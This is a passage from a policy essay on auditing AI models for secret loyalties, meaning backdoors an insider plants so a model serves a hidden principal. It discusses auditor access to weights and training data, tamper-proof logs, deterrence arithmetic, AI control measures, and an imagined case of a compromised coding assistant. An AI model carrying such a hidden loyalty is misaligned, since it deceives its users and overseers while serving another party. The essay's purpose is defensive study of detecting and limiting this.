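The main reply to the objection is that an auditor with more access may detect a loyalty that another auditor cannot. An auditor from a rival faction has a reason to insist on seeing the training data, while one who hopes for more work from the developer may settle for questioning the model.

Anthropic's test and the monitoring results suggest that access to training data helps auditors. The evidence that access to weights helps is more mixed. Banerjee and Aarne think examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that questioning misses. But the internal tools in *AuditBench* did worse than the best black-box ones, and Lamerton and Roger didn't try any on their loyal models. If a developer would give the factions only the data or the weights, the factions should probably ask for the data.

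There is less evidence that rivals would demand this access. The Gujarat and credit-rating studies show that auditors become more lenient when they depend on the client, but the studies didn't measure what access auditors asked for. Most of Brazil's parties ignored source code they already had a right to read. Developers can also refuse a demand, so a law would have to grant the access, and it could grant the same access to a neutral auditor.

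#### Records and testimony

Somebody has to install a secret loyalty, and doing so may leave evidence outside the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs of every change to the training data, and records of where the data came from. They would require more than one person to approve each model's release, and record who approved it, how it was tested and how it was meant to behave. They also suggest inserting known bad samples to check that the developer's filters still catch them.

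Auditors could compare these records with the model in use and interview the people who supposedly approved it. A party nominee with no technical training can recognise a missing signature or two conflicting accounts of a meeting. Political rivals might also be more willing to question a chief executive's story than an auditor who depends on the company, though no study has tested this at AI companies.

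Crypto AG shows the value and limits of such evidence. Journalists revealed the full story of its rigged cipher machines after obtaining internal histories from the CIA and German intelligence, but by then the operation had ended.

Logs are also much less useful if the suspect can control what goes into them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a complete record of training would probably take up too much storage.

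#### Deterrence

A possible audit might also discourage an insider from installing a loyalty in the first place. Suppose the insider would gain G if the loyalty stayed secret and lose L if it came out, and the chance of exposure is p. The plan pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

When tests of the model are weak, nearly all the deterrence comes from evidence outside the model. If only tests can expose the insider and they work 2% of the time, the loss from exposure has to be more than 49 times the possible gain to deter them. If logs and colleagues independently add a 20% chance of exposure, the total chance rises to about 22%, and the loss only has to be about 3.6 times the gain.

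Inspections have deterred pollution in Gujarat and cheating at polling stations in Ghana, but in both places the offenders knew that an inspector could detect the offence. An insider who is sure that nobody can find a hidden loyalty has little to fear from a test. There is no direct evidence that audits deter people from installing hidden loyalties.

But the insider can't be sure what auditors will be able to find in five years. Laboratories that retested stored doping samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes who had passed at the time. A neutral custodian could keep a model's weights, training data and logs for later tests. The prospect of a retest would do less to deter someone who expected the model to help them seize power before then.

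### Where rivals help and where they don't

Auditors can detect some loyalties with the access they have now, could detect others only with deeper access, and can't detect the rest by any known method. The table applies the earlier invented figures to each of these three groups, assuming that auditors with the necessary access always find a loyalty their methods can detect. The last column uses a lower chance that factions look for a loyalty at all, which may be more realistic given the example of Brazil.

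| Loyalty | Developer-chosen auditor | Rival factions, looking 90% of the time | Rival factions, looking 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable with present access | 18% | 86% | 29% |
| Detectable only with deeper access | 9% | 77% | 26% |
| Undetectable by any known method | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a loyalty can be detected with the access auditors have now, rival factions can help by naming more suspects, asking more varied questions and being willing to publish what they find. A neutral auditor who doesn't depend on the developer could do much of this too.

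If auditors can detect a loyalty only with deeper access, rival parties could help most by pushing for a law that gives auditors the training data and logs. The law would probably improve detection more than the auditors' party membership would. But a party that feared its opponent's model might be the one willing to fight for the law, and to complain when a developer handed over incomplete files.

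More testing by either party adds nothing if no known method can detect a loyalty. The parties can still examine the records, preserve the model and argue for limits on its use. Banerjee and Aarne describe AI control, which means assuming that a model may be compromised and trying to limit the damage. A ministry could monitor the model's work, give it only narrow tasks and isolate it from important systems. It could also buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work, which would help unless the same principal had corrupted them all.

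A loyalty has to affect something eventually to be useful to its principal, so monitoring may catch what an earlier test missed, though possibly too late. In an imaginary scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, researchers discover a compromised coding assistant nine months after its release, when banks and government agencies have already used it to write their software.

Auditors who find nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden loyalty or has one their methods can't detect. Better methods may detect more loyalties. According to Forethought, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* proposes measuring how well existing defences work against secret loyalties. Until someone measures this for models like the one being audited, no team can say what share of real loyalties it would catch.

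### What an honest clean report would say

A clean report can avoid some false assurance by stating what the auditors could have found. With invented details, it might read:

> Auditors named by the Democratic and Republican parties examined version 4.2 of this model from 1 March to 30 April. They had its weights, a sample of its training data and its release records. The developer did not give them the rest of the data or its staff's messages. They tested for loyalty to the 24 people and organisations in the annex, in the situations listed there, and found no evidence of any. The same methods detected 10 of 20 loyalties that engineers had planted in other models, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models. Real loyalties may be harder to find than planted ones, and we do not know what share of them these methods would detect. This result does not rule out a secret loyalty. It does not cover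 other people or organisations, other situations, later versions or loyalties that present methods cannot detect. It does not by itself justify using the model for more sensitive work.

The last sentence matters most for the ministry in the first example, because the harm there came from giving the model more sensitive work after a clean result. The parties could include this wording in the statement they sign before testing begins.

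Many people would never read the audit report. A developer would much prefer to announce only that its model had passed a bipartisan audit, and news outlets would probably repeat that in headlines. A law could require any advertisement or government contract that cites the audit to state how many planted loyalties the auditors missed.
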